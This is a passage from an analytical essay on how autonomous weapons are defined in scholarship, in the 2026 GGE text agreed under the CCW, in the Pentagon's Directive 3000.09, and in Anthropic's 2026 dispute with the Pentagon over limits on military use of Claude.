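Taddeo and Blanchard's remedy is a "value-neutral" definition based on computer science. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without another agent directly intervening. An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment, such as the weights in a neural network. The weapon may also be able to learn, which means changing the rules by which it moves from one state to another, but the definition doesn't require this. Militaries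 deploy the weapon to exert physical force, and it can "identify, select or attack" a target by itself. Taddeo and Blanchard leave human control out of the definition because they regard it as a choice about how to use the weapon.

Read literally, the "or" in that phrase seems to make the definition include the AMRAAM, a missile that homes in by itself on an aircraft the pilot has chosen. Taddeo and Blanchard may not have intended this, but a treaty that copied their wording would face the objection that Scharre and Horowitz raised about homing missiles. Here Taddeo and Blanchard's view conflicts with Horowitz's. If a definition determines which weapons a rule covers, even one written with neutral motives can favour one side when states put it into a treaty.

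Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, finds the opposite fault in the usual definitions. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), he points out that the Pentagon, the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many critics all use some version of "select and engage targets without human intervention". He argues that this wording covers ships' missile defences, anti-radar missiles, homing torpedoes and many loitering munitions. Most of these attack equipment, which often looks nothing like civilian objects. Critics who say that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians are therefore objecting to a class of weapons that mostly do not have to make that distinction.

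Wood's list is disputable. The 2012 directive puts homing munitions in the semi-autonomous class, and Scharre and Horowitz had used the anti-radar HARM missile as an example of a weapon that is not autonomous. Wood goes by the general wording and includes both kinds. People who study these weapons closely still read "select" in two ways, a decade after Roff asked what it meant, which is good evidence for Horowitz's complaint.

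But Wood also argues, against Horowitz, that existing law on protecting civilians applies to attacks, whatever the weapon is called. Wood imagines a command centre in a city with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill all of them. An armed quadcopter that sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle would probably kill three to five. If the target is important enough to justify the bomb, Wood argues, the law requires the commander to send the quadcopter, because it is expected to do less harm. Someone could object that the quadcopter would be aiming at civilians, even if by mistake. Wood replies that the bomb cannot distinguish between people at all, and that the commander directs both weapons at the same military target. Whether or not one accepts this reply, calling the quadcopter autonomous does not determine whether its use is legal under existing law, although Horowitz's thesis is mainly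 about new rules.

Lundgren and Wood give up the search for a single definition in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (draft dated November 3, 2026). They observe that a geneticist and a hunter need different definitions of a yellow Labrador. They reject the standard wording as too broad because, read literally, it covers combat dogs and even human soldiers. They add that it leaves out a temporarily broken weapon, because it covers only weapons that "can" select targets.

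They reject Taddeo and Blanchard's definition as too demanding. Some of their criticisms are good. For example, if a weapon is autonomous only when someone deploys it to exert force, a missile-armed drone stops being an autonomous weapon whenever it flies a reconnaissance mission. Their main charge, that the definition is not neutral, is weaker. They argue that weapons that rewrite their own programming in the field could not pass a legal review, so the definition would make every autonomous weapon illegal from the start. But Taddeo and Blanchard do not require that ability, and they say explicitly that a rule-based system can qualify.

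Lundgren and Wood's base definition covers "machine-based weapon systems" that, if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input" once activated. Users of the definition then add whatever their purpose requires, such as the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, or whether the weapon targets people or equipment. A rule about weapons that target people could use a definition that leaves out missile defences, while a rule about testing software could cover both kinds of weapon.

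Lundgren and Wood also want a base definition to be "time-neutral", meaning that nobody should design it to ensure that the weapons do or don't exist. Scharre and Horowitz broke this rule in 2015 when they inferred that a definition covering many existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. The two approaches are incompatible on that point, but in most other respects Lundgren and Wood extend Horowitz's argument. They reason that if the choice of definition decides what a rule covers, people should work out what they want to cover and then write the definition to fit.

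This is good advice for a defence ministry writing its own policy, because the ministry can choose the purpose itself. Treaty negotiators have to agree on the purpose, and the additions would give them much to disagree about. A weapon built to destroy tanks, for example, targets equipment but also kills the crews. Lundgren and Wood ask everyone involved to be open about the political aims behind the definitions they prefer, but a government that benefits from a narrow definition may be unwilling to do so.

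## Have definitions since 2016 had the consequences the essay expected?

China's position in 2018 shows how little a ban can cost a government that writes its own definition. In a paper for the CCW that April, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS):

- lethality, meaning a payload and other means sufficient to kill
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the whole task
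- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

A weapon that lacks any one of these five characteristics falls outside the category, and so outside the ban that China endorsed that month. The Phalanx has only the first, since its crew can override it, it fires only at incoming threats, and it does not learn. The AMRAAM is excluded because a pilot launches it at an aircraft, and because it neither learns nor attacks regardless of target. The Harpy, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s, comes closer to meeting the definition. Nobody directs it after launch, and if its operators cannot call it back, it has three of the five characteristics.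 But the ban would not cover it either, because it attacks only radars and cannot expand its own abilities.

An old-fashioned landmine probably comes closest of any existing weapon to meeting the definition, since it kills whoever steps on it and nobody can call it off. It falls outside the definition only because it doesn't learn.

Few future weapons would meet China's definition. The laws of war already forbid inherently indiscriminate weapons, and commanders are unlikely to ask for a weapon that nobody can stop. China also supported banning only the use of such weapons, which would leave states free to develop them.

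The wording of China's definition fits Horowitz's prediction, since it would exclude every weapon in service from a ban. But no ban followed, so the definition never changed how any weapon was regulated. Its main effect was on China's reputation among campaigners. In 2022 China used the same five characteristics to describe only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and left room for acceptable ones that states could regulate. This was more useful because states could then discuss a broad class of weapons without proposing to ban all of it.

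### The experts agree on a definition

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first met in 2017 and took almost nine years to agree on a description of the weapons. In 2023 the CCW's members told it to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that no member had to commit to a treaty in advance. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, used a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of talks.

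The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of December 18, described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The combination could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Three notes followed:

- A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters for its targets.
- It still counted if someone could use it without killing, for instance to destroy objects.
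- States might later exclude certain types of system.

This wording is much broader than China's. It covers the Harpy and, in automatic mode, the Phalanx. Three of China's five characteristics appear in the draft as rules instead of as parts of the definition. States may not use inherently indiscriminate weapons, they should make sure that people can deactivate a LAWS in time, and they should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission through real-time machine learning. Under China's paper, a weapon that somebody can switch off is not a LAWS.

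By the last session, which opened on August 31, 2026, the draft also said that a system was not a LAWS if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's debate, records this wording. Turkey wanted the exclusion preserved in full, and Italy supported it.

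The exclusion is very close to the American idea of a semi-autonomous weapon. It would clearly cover the AMRAAM, whose status was debatable under both the Red Cross wording of 2015 and Crootof's, because the pilot has chosen the aircraft. But it has the weakness that Gubrud found in the directive, since his anti-ship missile would also be excluded if the fleet it searches for is a "specific group". The draft excluded a weapon if a person determined a specific group of targets, but not if the person merely described a kind of target, and it gave no test for telling these apart.

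Delegates disagreed about the main sentence too. France wanted it broad and technologically neutral, since the rules would come later in the text. It also opposed defining lethality, because international humanitarian law does not define it. Sri Lanka opposed any change that would narrow the scope. To add certainty, South Africa suggested defining a LAWS as a system that can "positively" identify a target. Under that wording, a weapon too unreliable to identify anything positively might have fallen outside the rules.

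The United States asked to remove "functionally integrated", add lethality, replace "humans" with "human beings", and drop a phrase about target characteristics from the notes. The first three requests concern the main sentence, and the wording the group adopted that Friday moves towards the American position on each.

| | Draft of December 2025 | US proposal of August 31, 2026 | Adopted September 4, 2026 |
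|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts fit together | "functionally integrated" | "integrated functions" | "operating together" |
| Lethality | Non-lethal use does not exclude a weapon | "with lethal force" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Who does not intervene | "a human operator" | a "human being" | "a human being operating the system" |

It is hard to tell from the open sessions how the final version came about. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair asked delegates on September 3 to leave the paragraph out of that day's debate because he was "still doing some thinking" about it.

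The change on lethality probably matters less than it seems, because a weapon only has to be capable of engaging a target in a way that kills someone. The Harpy still qualifies because the radars it attacks may have crews, and so does the Phalanx, which can fire at crewed aircraft. An interceptor that can hit only rockets might now fall outside the definition.

The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" may matter more. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that the old phrase limited the category to components that a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would fall outside it, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair thought the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, another system may confirm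 it and a third may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new phrase could make a sensor or analytical software part of a weapon system merely because it can contribute. States might then have to give it the legal review they give new weapons.

Definitions based on selecting and engaging targets seemed to miss Horowitz's battle-planning system. Under the 2026 wording, planning software that passes targets to armed drones could count as a component of a LAWS, though software that passes the same targets to soldiers still would not. If Sari is right, the change delegates made to remove a disputed phrase also extended the category to things few of them had discussed. That would be a strong example of how definitions shape regulation, as Horowitz argues, although the text is not yet law.

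### What the agreed definition did not settle

All 128 parties to the CCW accepted the text. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Governments thus accepted a definition that covers weapons they already own. Scharre and Horowitz had taken such coverage as a sign that a definition was mistaken.

States could probably accept the draft definition because the rules attached to it were mild. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. It objected that the rules did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That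 limit matters because a civilian bus carrying troops is a military target only while they are aboard, and an autonomous weapon might strike it after they have left. During the final week, the chair also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully, explaining that some delegations would not accept "shall" and that "should" might weaken existing obligations.

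Horowitz's thesis is strongest when the only proposal is a total ban, since every weapon that meets the definition would then be illegal. The GGE's text prohibits some weapons and uses and regulates the rest, so what states may do with a weapon that meets the definition depends on the later paragraphs. A navy could therefore accept that its Phalanx is a LAWS without expecting to have to give it up.

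The agreement also committed governments to little. Turkey described the whole text as a "technical, non-binding reference". A government may accept a broad definition in such a document but oppose it in a treaty, and Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any negotiations.

Many states were ready to negotiate before they had a final definition. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the unfinished rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also judged the final report good enough to start from, although the report did not reflect all the progress delegates had made.

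The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16, 2026. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International and plainly wanted a treaty, but the account is detailed. On Friday the proposed "framework protocol" became a "protocol", and then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, delegates were considering a text that committed them to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, both had been removed, and states had decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open.

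In Løvold's account, delegates argued over wording all week, but not over what an autonomous weapon is. They had an agreed description of the weapons and still could not start negotiating a treaty, which is strong evidence for Sauer's view that the lack of a definition was never the main obstacle. The definition was only ten weeks old and left a good deal open, as a defender of Horowitz could point out. But Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to any negotiations, and no definition would have changed that.

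### The Pentagon's revised directive

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, when Horowitz directed its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Horowitz (2025) confirms that his office rewrote the policy.

The new definition changes the 2012 definition's "a human operator" to "an operator", and "human-supervised" weapons become "operator-supervised" ones. Removing "human" moves no weapon from one class to another, because the revised glossary defines an operator as a person. The policy also still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. These provisions convincingly answer the critical reading that the Pentagon had allowed software to act as the operator, so that one machine could supervise another.

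Misunderstandings of the directive seem to have had more effect than its revision. Horowitz writes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, does not require a "human in the loop", and puts no limits on research or prototypes. Yet he recalls that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were forbidden, while advocacy groups imagined it was stockpiling killer robots.

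Horowitz wants the US military to adopt autonomy faster, so he has a reason to stress how permissive the policy is. But if he is right that these myths created real barriers, officials held back from weapons the policy allowed because they misunderstood it. That would be a practical consequence of a definition, of a kind the essay did not emphasise. The mistake would be understandable, because the 2012 directive set default limits and required senior approval to go beyond them.

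Horowitz's emphasis had shifted by then. In slides from 2021 he still called clear definitions essential to an enforceable agreement, though he also named alternatives. In 2025 he suggested dropping the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, which he and Scharre had used ten years earlier to explain autonomy. He thought this language implied constant human supervision, which even ordinary weapons do not have. He preferred to ask whether an accountable person had made an informed decision to use force.

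Horowitz tests this on an imaginary air-to-air missile. A commander authorises the attack and a pilot launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, looks for a target with a computer-vision algorithm and destroys it. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch. Horowitz compares it to the AMRAAM and finds that the only difference is a smarter seeker. That may be right about who is responsible, but it does not determine whether the missile is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Pentagon has to know that before it can decide whether the missile needs senior review, so the old question about "selecting" a target still has a practical consequence.

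In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That July, Just Security published a proposal by Noah Tan to keep the existing classes and clarify them. Tan sees the main gap in the phrase "specific target group". The Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, which suggests that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but nothing shows where the limit is.

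Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected, and whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible for a mistake. The same software could be semi-autonomous at takeoff and arguably autonomous when the drones fire. The exclusion in the GGE's August draft would have had the same problem, since it also depended on a "specific group".

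Tan also asks the Pentagon to say how it classifies AI that plans operations and proposes courses of action. Definitions centred on the weapon may not cover such AI, which is similar to the problem with Horowitz's third level.

### Anthropic and "fully autonomous weapons"

In February 2026 the question of how to define autonomous weapons moved from treaties and directives to a supplier's terms. The AI company Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on the US military's use of its model Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He did not object to them in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but considered current AI too unreliable to run them.

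The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

Horowitz complained that "fully autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, and the two statements support his complaint. Amodei's description seems not to cover the Phalanx, because its operator can intervene, although the directive classes it as autonomous. Parnell's phrase may cover no weapon at all. Horowitz had argued a year earlier that a human always authorises the use of force, and on that view no weapon operates without human involvement. The Pentagon could therefore have kept Parnell's assurance and still used Claude in a weapon that Anthropic meant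 to rule out.

Even so, a shared definition would probably not have prevented the dispute. Both sides said they did not currently want to put Claude in such weapons. They disagreed about whether a supplier may set limits beyond the law. That question mattered under American policy because the directive does not prohibit any autonomous weapon and the government can rewrite it. If the Pentagon had accepted the phrase, its meaning would have mattered, because someone would then have had to decide, for example, whether Claude could choose targets for a drone swarm whose operator has a few seconds to call off each attack.
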